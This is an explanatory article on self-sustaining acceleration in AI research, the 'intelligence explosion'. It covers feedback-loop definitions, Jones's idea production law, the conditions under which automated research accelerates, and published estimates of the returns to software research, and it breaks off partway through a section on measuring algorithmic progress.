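# Self-sustaining acceleration in AI capabilities: when AI research feeds on its own results

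## The loop, its parts, and what "self-sustaining" means

Self-sustaining acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help find better ways to build AI systems, the resulting systems find further improvements faster, and progress keeps speeding up even though nobody adds researchers or computing power. The idea dates from the 1960s. It has moved from speculation into economics and policy because AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), these systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Researchers disagree about how far this help can compound, partly because they use the same words for different things.

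### What goes into AI progress

A company trains an AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large body of examples or score well on practice tasks. The result depends on how much computation the company uses for this (the training compute, T), on the data, and on the quality of the methods. To improve the methods, human researchers (L) propose changes, say to the structure of the network, and test them in smaller training runs. These tests use a great deal of experiment compute (E). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Finished models can now do part of the research too, which takes inference compute (K). Research effort (R) combines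 the human researchers, the automated researchers and the experiments into a single quantity.

Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of that compute, so it doubles when the same result needs half as much. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700, or about nine and a half doublings of A.

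Multiplying A by T gives effective compute. A company that doubles both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency has four times the effective compute, and its next model should be about as good as one trained on four times the hardware with the old methods. This formula treats chips and ideas as interchangeable, which is a simplification because some methods help only in very large training runs. Data is also hard to classify. It is a separate input to capabilities, but a better filter for training text lowers the compute needed for a given result and so also counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

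### Measuring capabilities

There is no agreed unit for what a model can do (its capabilities, C). Two summary measures recur in the literature.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models fail nearly all of it and strong ones solve nearly all of it. The index therefore estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, on one scale. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

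METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of computer tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and reports the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares this to mean time between failures, the engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. A model that never failed at tasks of this kind would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity, because the tasks do not test for those.

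Whether capabilities are accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate over the years. That looks like linear progress, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the odds of a program beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Both descriptions are valid. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the ECI as their measure of C, so a steady gain in points per year counts as steady percentage growth, and acceleration means gaining more points this year than last. Algorithmic efficiency mostly avoids this problem because a halving of compute is a halving in any unit, and many models of the loop track A for that reason.

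### Once round the loop

Suppose researchers at an AI company find a change to the training method that halves the compute needed for a given result, doubling algorithmic efficiency. The company trains its next model on the same chips, now with twice the effective compute, and gets a more capable model. It uses that model for AI research, where the model writes experiment code, reads results and suggests what to try next. If the change also reduces the compute needed to run a model, the same inference compute supports more copies. Research effort increases without new hires, and the next improvement arrives sooner than it otherwise would have.

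Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. There is also a shorter loop, in which algorithmic efficiency directly affects the pace of new discoveries. Past discoveries can make new ones easier by supplying tools and concepts, or harder by using up the easy ideas.

Elasticity measures how strongly one link in the loop affects the next. It is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more research effort raises the pace of discovery by 0.6%, the elasticity is 0.6. The elasticities around a loop multiply, so one very weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. For example, a model that is brilliant at writing code may still add little to progress if every idea has to wait for scarce experiment compute.

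Software has attracted most of the attention because its loop is short. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The software loop still takes time, because a long training run can last three months or more.

### Four terms that people confuse

Much writing on the subject slides between four ideas. Cunningham and colleagues separate them roughly as follows.

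| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today goes back into it as an input tomorrow |
| Full automatability of AI research | AI can make improvements on its own that match those of human researchers, at the same cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to speed up progress in AI capabilities while all exogenous inputs stay fixed |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities reach infinity in a finite time |

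An input is exogenous if its growth comes from outside the loop under study. Automatability is weaker than automation, because a company might keep human researchers for years after it could replace them, out of habit or to comply with the law.

Feedback loops are common in engineering. For example, engineers use computers to design computer chips, and the better chips run better design tools. This loop has run for decades with people doing much of the work, so a feedback loop can exist well short of full automation.

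Full automation of AI research doesn't necessarily bring acceleration. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems do all its research. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research they do in a month, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. If each requires only one and a half times as much work, the second takes 9 months and the third a little under 7, so progress speeds up. The two cases differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

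In theory, AI progress can also accelerate without full automation. The acceleration depends on how much a better model increases research effort, and that increase can be large while people still do part of the work.

If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate. Ord considers this dangerous enough by itself, but it isn't self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate rises only once.

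Infinite growth is the most demanding of the four. If each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last (12 months, 9, 6.75 and so on), the times add up to 48 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, described a similar series in 1985 for computers that do the research on faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the third takes six months, so the total is again four years. Real systems would hit some limit first, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity.

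Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. Suppose capability grows by 10% in the first month, and the monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points each month. After a year, capability is about 310 times its starting level and the growth rate is still rising, but capability is finite on every future date. Ord argues that this kind of growth is the more likely one if acceleration happens at all. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

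Many authors use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than the table does. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less, and the 310-fold year could well qualify. So two people may disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible while expecting the same thing to happen.

### When companies buy more chips

Progress that speeds up because companies buy more hardware is harder to classify. Suppose an AI company has doubled its training compute every year, then raises a large sum from investors and starts to quadruple it every year. Its effective compute grows faster and its models improve faster. But this acceleration came from an exogenous input, the investors' money, and it would disappear if training compute were held fixed, so it fails the test in the definition.

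Suppose instead that the company pays for the chips by selling access to its models. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which help make better models, so the purchase is now part of a longer loop. In the simpler models of Cunningham and colleagues, compute is exogenous and fixed. In a later one, it is paid for by economic output, which can mean a country's GDP or one firm's revenue. The same order of chips can count as outside help in one analysis and as feedback in another, depending on what the analyst includes in the loop. Actual AI companies fall somewhere between the two cases, since much of their spending is financed by outside investors who are betting on future capabilities.

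The term "software intelligence explosion" avoids the ambiguity by specifying in advance which inputs can change. It means self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, with physical compute and human labour held constant. Despite the name, it does not require infinite growth.

### From Good to "recursive self-improvement"

The British statistician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He reasoned that once engineers had a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, they could educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively. He guessed this would happen in 1978. In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than ever before in any science, which does not require infinite growth.

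The famous version of the intelligence explosion argument appeared in I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument treats automating machine design as sufficient to cause one.

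The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, probably from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who was using it by 2001 and popularised it in a series of blog posts in December 2008. In those posts it meant an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Yudkowsky, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond so that it compounds, instead of spending it and getting the same sum every year. He did not think that recursion guaranteed growth. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be applied to itself, but it gains speed only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall like these or improve very fast, because anything in between would need a finely balanced law of diminishing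 returns.

The term has since taken on several meanings. Ord applies it to everything from research that humans still mostly do to research that AI does alone, even when the gains fade. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical work by Wen and colleagues (2026), requires that the gains increase the system's capacity to make further gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration instead.

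Good's argument does not show that a series of ever better machines leads to an explosion. Suppose his first machine scores 100 for its skill at designing machines, and it designs one that scores 110. That one designs a machine that scores 115, the next reaches 117.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a successor better than itself, as Good said, but none reaches 120. To get an explosion, he needed a further premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied one, which he called the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That may be true, but it does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

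There is good reason to expect gains to shrink, because researchers tend to take the easy improvements first. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that this is a very basic cause of diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and other economists supported this view in 2020 with their finding that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research. Those industries had to recruit more people, but an AI company that improves its models gets more research effort from the chips it already owns. Good's inference therefore doesn't hold if ideas get harder to find, but the outcome still depends on whether the difficulty of the next improvement grows faster than the research effort available to find it.

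## The condition for acceleration under diminishing returns

Economists have a standard formula for weighing research effort against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It comes from growth theory, the study of long-run economic growth. In many models of the early 1990s, a country with more researchers had a permanently higher growth rate. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) rejected that prediction because it did not fit the record of industrialised economies, and proposed this formula for the production of ideas instead. Most recent models of self-sustaining acceleration begin with some version of it.

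### Jones's law

Applied to AI, the law gives the amount by which algorithmic efficiency (A) improves per unit of time:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, and δ is a constant for the general productivity of research. The exponents λ and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

The duplication parameter, λ, describes how much faster discoveries come when more research is done at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of discovery. λ is usually lower because people working in parallel try the same ideas and spend time coordinating. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes discovery about 1.5 times as fast, and ten times the effort makes it about four times as fast.

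Idea difficulty, β, is about research that comes later. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the formula into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is zero, the same team can improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 1.41, so a team that used to manage 10% a year now manages about 7%. Old discoveries may still be useful in this case. The absolute improvement per year rises by about 40% when A doubles, but it would have to rise by 100% to maintain the growth rate.

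### Growth with a fixed number of researchers

If a company never changes its research staff or experiment compute, R is constant, and the growth rate falls as A rises for any β above zero. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next three take 17, 24 and 34 months. Progress continues, but ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 75 years.

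Steady growth requires R^λ to grow as fast as A^β. If R grows at a rate g_R and A at a rate g_A, this means that λ × g_R = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so research effort that grows by 10% a year sustains efficiency growth of 12% a year. Jones concluded from this kind of relationship that long-run economic growth depends on population growth, because a growing population supplies more researchers.

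When effort grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort does. So r is also the number of doublings of A for each doubling of cumulative effort. Cumulative effort is the more natural measure because, as Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a company that doubles its staff overnight does not immediately have technology that is twice as good.

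Better technology can also enlarge the population that does the research. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that growth rates had risen substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. Kremer's equations for this feedback produce accelerating growth. An AI company could have a similar feedback without waiting for the human population to grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes efficiency gains as population growth for AI labour, because they let the same chips run more automated researchers.

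### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of A doubles the number of automated researchers those chips can run. Research effort is then proportional to A, so R = cA, where c depends on the amount of hardware. Putting this into the growth-rate formula gives

growth rate of A = δ × (cA)^λ / A^β = k × A^(λ−β)

where k collects the constants. The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r is above one.

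| Returns to research | Time for each new doubling of A | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 (λ < β) | Longer than the last | Fading |
| r equal to 1 (λ = β) | Same as the last | Exponential |
| r above 1 (λ > β) | Shorter than the last | Accelerating |

Every doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the larger workforce can complete the next doubling in less time. When r is above one, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the workforce. If nobody duplicates anyone else's work (λ = 1), r is about 0.63 in the earlier example where each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, and about 1.71 where each takes one and a half times as much.

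Exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal, and there is no obvious reason why they should be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that people might keep progress near this boundary anyway, by adding restrictions when it seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with Covid lockdowns.

### A worked example

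Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so its doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6, although they know of no good evidence for it. With that value and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the last. With β = 0.75, it takes 2^0.15, or about 1.11, times as long. The table starts each case with a doubling time of 12 months.

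| Doubling of A | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 3rd | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| 5th | 9.1 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| 10th | 6.4 months | 12 months | 30.6 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 years | 10 years | 16.7 years |

The three cases look similar at first. After three doublings, the accelerating case is only about six months ahead of the fading one, a gap that would be hard to detect with any real measure of algorithmic efficiency.

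Progress can still be fast when growth is fading. With β = 0.75, the same ten doublings would take 17 years with automated research and 264 years with a fixed human staff, so automation makes a large difference even when r is below one. The starting speed also matters. In an example from Forethought, AI systems take over research when efficiency is doubling every month. With r = 0.7 and no duplication, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

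### Why the formula reaches infinity

In the accelerating case, the doubling times form a geometric series. Let q be 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933. The total time for all future doublings, in months, is

S = 12 + 12q + 12q² + 12q³ + …

Multiplying the series by q gives the same series without its first term, so S − qS = 12. Therefore S = 12/(1 − q), which is about 179 months. According to the formula, A doubles infinitely many times in just under 15 years. The first ten doublings take half of that time, the next ten take half of what remains, and so on.

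A real system would depart from this path long before the end. After 86 doublings, the next one would take less than a day. If the first AI able to automate AI research needed a training run of 10^28 operations, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a company could by then train an equally capable system with about 130 operations. Large savings would run out well before that point. The minimum time needed for each research cycle would also limit the pace.

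Ord compares the formula to an exponential curve for a growing population, which can fit well for many generations before overcrowding slows growth. A model that reaches infinity can likewise describe much of the growth before limits matter.

The infinity also depends partly on the choice of formula. When growth depends on a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a fixed date. Other formulas let growth accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Suppose A is the number of automated researchers, and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A. Then dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, and Ord shows that A stays finite at every date.

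### How sharply growth accelerates

Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ − β, so two processes with the same r can have very different speeds. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the doublings take 15 years in total. Halving both parameters leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the total rises to 29 years.

This slower case matches the central assumptions of Davidson and Houlden, in which research effort rises less than proportionally with A. In their model, research needs both thinking and experiments, and the compute for experiments is fixed. They assume that doubling thinking raises research effort by a factor of only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, which halves the effective λ from 0.6 to 0.3. They set β to 0.25, so r remains 1.2 once it is redefined to include this adjustment.

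If β were still 0.5, the same adjustment would reduce r to 0.6, and progress in the example would fade instead of accelerating. So the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same warning about its own version of the model, where the simple condition makes acceleration look too likely if progress depends on experiments that do not get much cheaper.

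Another difficulty with setting R equal to cA is that A measures how little compute a company needs to train a model of a given quality, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how little compute it takes to run one. The two often improve together, but not necessarily at the same rate. The equation also makes the researchers more numerous but no smarter. Ord says that such models describe a "labour explosion" and leave the intelligence explosion unmodelled. Since a company could also use its research to build smarter systems, he treats these models as a kind of lower bound.

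### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues avoid these problems by following each link in the loop separately. They ask how much dA/dt, the absolute rate at which A improves, rises when A is 1% higher and all outside inputs are the same. If dA/dt rises by more than 1%, it has risen by a larger percentage than A, so the growth rate has gone up; if it rises by less than 1%, the growth rate has gone down.

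A higher A affects the pace of improvement by two routes. The direct route is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, whose elasticity in Jones's law is 1 − β. The other route is the core feedback loop, which runs through capabilities (C) and research effort. Elasticities multiply along a route, and separate routes add up, because their small percentage effects do. The condition for acceleration is therefore

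(1 − β) + λ × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here ε(R,C) is the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in capabilities, and ε(C,A) is the percentage increase in capabilities from a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency.

In the simple model, where effort rises in proportion to A, the last two elasticities multiply to one. The accelerating example then has a total of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the fading example has 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85. Ord calls this total r, but most other authors use r for λ/β, so the accelerating example has an r of 1.1 in his notation and 1.2 in theirs. Both quantities cross one at the same point in the simple model, but readers can't compare their values directly.

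The method extends to more complicated loops by counting additional routes, such as AI systems earning money that pays for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive when the combined technological and economic loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

### Three factors

The condition becomes easier to use after some rearranging. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > β. Dividing by β then gives

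(λ/β) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The three factors are the returns to research, the response of research effort to capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. The division works only if β is positive. If β were zero, a fixed human staff could sustain exponential growth, and if β were negative, growth would accelerate without help from AI.

The threshold for acceleration is r = 1 only when research effort rises by the same percentage as efficiency. Suppose r is 1.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises research effort by 0.4%. The product, 1.2 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.96, is below one, so growth slows slightly even though r is above one. Conversely, with r = 0.8, progress accelerates if a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1.5%, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. This could happen if better methods make automated researchers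 both more numerous and more capable.

Davidson and Houlden include capability gains in r itself. They count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would. Their r already contains some of the gains that Cunningham and colleagues assign to the other two factors, so multiplying it by those factors would count some of those gains twice.

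The lack of an agreed unit for capabilities matters little here, as long as both factors use the same index. If researchers replaced their index C with its square, a 1% gain in efficiency would raise the index by twice as many percent, but each percent would be worth half as much research effort, so the product would be the same. An estimate based on one benchmark score, however, cannot be combined with an estimate based on another.

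Researchers can estimate the returns to research, r, from past growth rates. When growth is steady, g_A = r × g_R, so r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (g_A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (g_R). But humans did almost all past research. To apply the estimate to AI systems, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, automated researchers and experiments all feed into one quantity, R, which affects discovery in the same way regardless of its makeup. This assumption might be wrong. If AI systems are good at finding small optimisations but poor at finding new approaches, they could run out of ideas much sooner than people did, and an r estimated from human research would be too high.

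### Why the condition can hold for a while and then fail

The elasticities describe how the loop responds at a particular time, and they can change as the technology improves. For instance, research effort has probably become more responsive to capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do much research.

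Suppose, for example, that human and automated researchers do the same work, so their contributions add up, and only the automated part grows with A. If AI does 10% of the research, a 1% increase in automated research raises total effort by only 0.1%. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth would slow until AI did five-sixths of the research, then accelerate.

Elasticities can also fall, which would turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process reduces total compute to 75% of its original level. A second doubling reduces it to 62.5%, and a third to about 56%. The total never falls below 50%, however efficient that process becomes. A 1% improvement in the process saves about 0.5% of the total at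 the start, but only about 0.11% after three doublings. The acceleration stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other process.

Some improvements have a low ceiling. If the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic run at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, better programming can at most double their speed. Capabilities might have a ceiling too. In that case, algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while models stopped getting much better, because each further gain in efficiency would add less to capabilities.

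Davidson and Houlden model the approach to a limit by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and there is room for 36 doublings. Then r falls to one after six doublings, a sixth of the way to the limit. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the seventh and eighth take about 9.3 months each, so the acceleration is mild. Progress then slows, and the fourteenth doubling takes longer than the first. The straight-line decline in r is a convenient assumption, and they say it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

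Ideas may not get steadily harder to find. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post on growth theory, cautions against relying too much on models like Jones's. Economists often support those models with evidence that steady progress on individual products has taken more and more research. According to the post, the same evidence also fits an account in which entrepreneurs replace products that have become too hard to improve with new ones that have more room for improvement. In AI, the equivalent would be to abandon an exhausted family of methods for a new one. Progress would slow within each family and speed up after each switch, so an estimate of β from one family could be inaccurate for the next.

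## Measuring the returns to AI research

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research, from records of how fast a technology improved and how much research went into it, because no theory predicts its value. Both records are poor for AI, since companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, and nobody has a full count of the people and experiments behind the improvements. Central estimates of r for different kinds of software run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the ranges around them include 1.

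### The growth-ratio method

The simplest estimate divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort (g_A / g_R), which gives r when growth is steady. Cunningham and colleagues derive this by taking the logarithm of the growth rate in Jones's law, δ × R^λ / A^β, and asking how it changes over time. The constant δ drops out, which leaves

proportional change in g_A per year = λ × g_R − β × g_A

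When growth is steady, the left side of the equation is zero, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. When growth is fast, each rate must be the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is 1.10 / 0.69, or about 1.6.

The same equation implies that the ratio overestimates r when progress is slowing down, because β × g_A is then larger than λ × g_R, and underestimates r when progress is speeding up. In the extreme case, a company that freezes its research effort and still improves its algorithms by 20% in a year has an infinite ratio, whatever its r.

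Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error of this kind in computer chess. They studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records of its strength and the work that went into it. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. They converted gains in Elo rating into gains in efficiency, treating about 99 Elo points as equal to a halving of the compute needed. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4.

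They then fitted Jones's law, with random fluctuations added, to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency. They used maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed history most probable. This gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio. With these parameters and the average growth rates, the equation above implies that Stockfish's growth rate falls by about 17% a year. The standard error of r is 0.15, so a value slightly above one is still compatible with the data.

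Even this estimate has weaknesses. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and one such event can influence the whole fit. Developers may also have run more tests when the program seemed likely to improve, in which case progress partly caused the research. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for that.

Steady growth makes estimates of the ratio r more reliable but makes its two exponents, λ and β, harder to estimate separately. In the US productivity data that Erdil and colleagues examined, research and productivity rise together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information as three for separating λ from β. How sharply growth accelerates depends on λ − β, so the speed of an acceleration would remain uncertain even with a reliable value of r.

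### Estimates for other industries and for software

The best-known estimates for other industries come from Bloom and colleagues (2020). They put r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. Productivity here means the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men. They considered many more cases than they reported. For example, they dropped the falling price of artificial light because they could not add up the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

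Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US data and estimated r at 0.25, but they found little evidence in the data that the number of researchers affects productivity. Their test for this effect gave a p-value of 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas the same test for chess gave 0.004. The low r for the US economy therefore depends on a prior belief that more researchers lead to more productivity.

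Estimates of r are much higher for computer hardware. Forethought cites earlier estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These estimates may be too high, but r clearly varies so much between fields that a figure for the national economy is a poor guide to AI software.

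Few kinds of software have records as good as Stockfish's. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two older fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement. They measured research effort by counting the researchers who published on each subject. Since one growth rate cannot determine several unknown parameters, they used Bayesian inference. They started with a deliberately vague assumption, that r had a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37.5, and calculated how the single observation should change it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models for Epoch AI in 2025.

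The table gives 90% ranges for the Bayesian estimates and standard errors (SE) for the maximum-likelihood ones.

| Field | Source | Central r | Range or error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | – | Productivity and researcher numbers |
| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | SE 0.06 | Maximum likelihood, same data |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | SE 0.15 | Maximum likelihood |
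| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Bayesian |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Bayesian |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Bayesian |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Bayesian |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | Wide | Bayesian |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | Wide | Bayesian |
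| Algorithms in general | Forethought | 4 | – | Growth ratio, very rough |
| AI software | Forethought | – | 1–4 | Judgement from several fields |
| AI software, fixed compute | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Judgement |

These results are not fully independent. Forethought started from the estimates of Erdil and colleagues, especially the one for computer vision, and adjusted them by judgement. It allowed up to a doubling for improvements beyond training algorithms, such as better prompting and tools, and plausibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. These adjustments account for much of the gap between the measured 1.4 and the top of Forethought's range, 4. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes an adjustment for a fixed amount of compute, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.89 for language models.

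The figure of 3.54 for SAT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, is weak evidence about AI. The efficiency of these solvers doubled every two years, while that of vision systems doubled every nine months. SAT solvers have a higher r because their research community grew slowly. The growth ratios imply that the number of authors rose by about 9% a year for SAT solvers and almost 90% a year for computer vision. The two-year doubling time is also a rough inference from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

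Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data, while Forethought prefers computer vision because it is closer to the most advanced AI systems. The central estimate of returns is below one for chess and above one for computer vision, but neither establishes whether returns are above one for language models. The reinforcement learning estimate is also limited, because it measures how much practice a system needs rather than the compute needed to train or run it.

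### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers disagree even about the numerator of the growth ratio for language models. These models first learn to predict text (pretraining), then learn from feedback and practice problems (post-training). Most studies measure mainly pretraining because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

The next table lists the main estimates. Anson Ho collected most of them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). The last column assumes that research effort triples every year.

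| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly gain | Range | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole process | 3.5× | 2–40× | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× | 1.6 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× | 2.7 |
| Ho, February 2026 | Whole process | 10× | 2–50× | 2.1 |

The second row uses the 3.5-fold rate given by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI lists the same study's rate as threefold and says the study mostly covers pretraining. Ho's tenfold figure is a best guess based on the other studies, and Ho says it could change from one day to the next.

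If research effort triples yearly, threefold yearly progress gives an r of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.0, and tenfold progress gives ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1. The correction from threefold to tenfold slightly more than doubles r, whereas Ho expects it to raise r several-fold. The increase is smaller because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Ho's guess ranges from twofold to fiftyfold, which gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6.

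#### How researchers measure the rate

One approach is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute they needed fell. Few models qualify, so one unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

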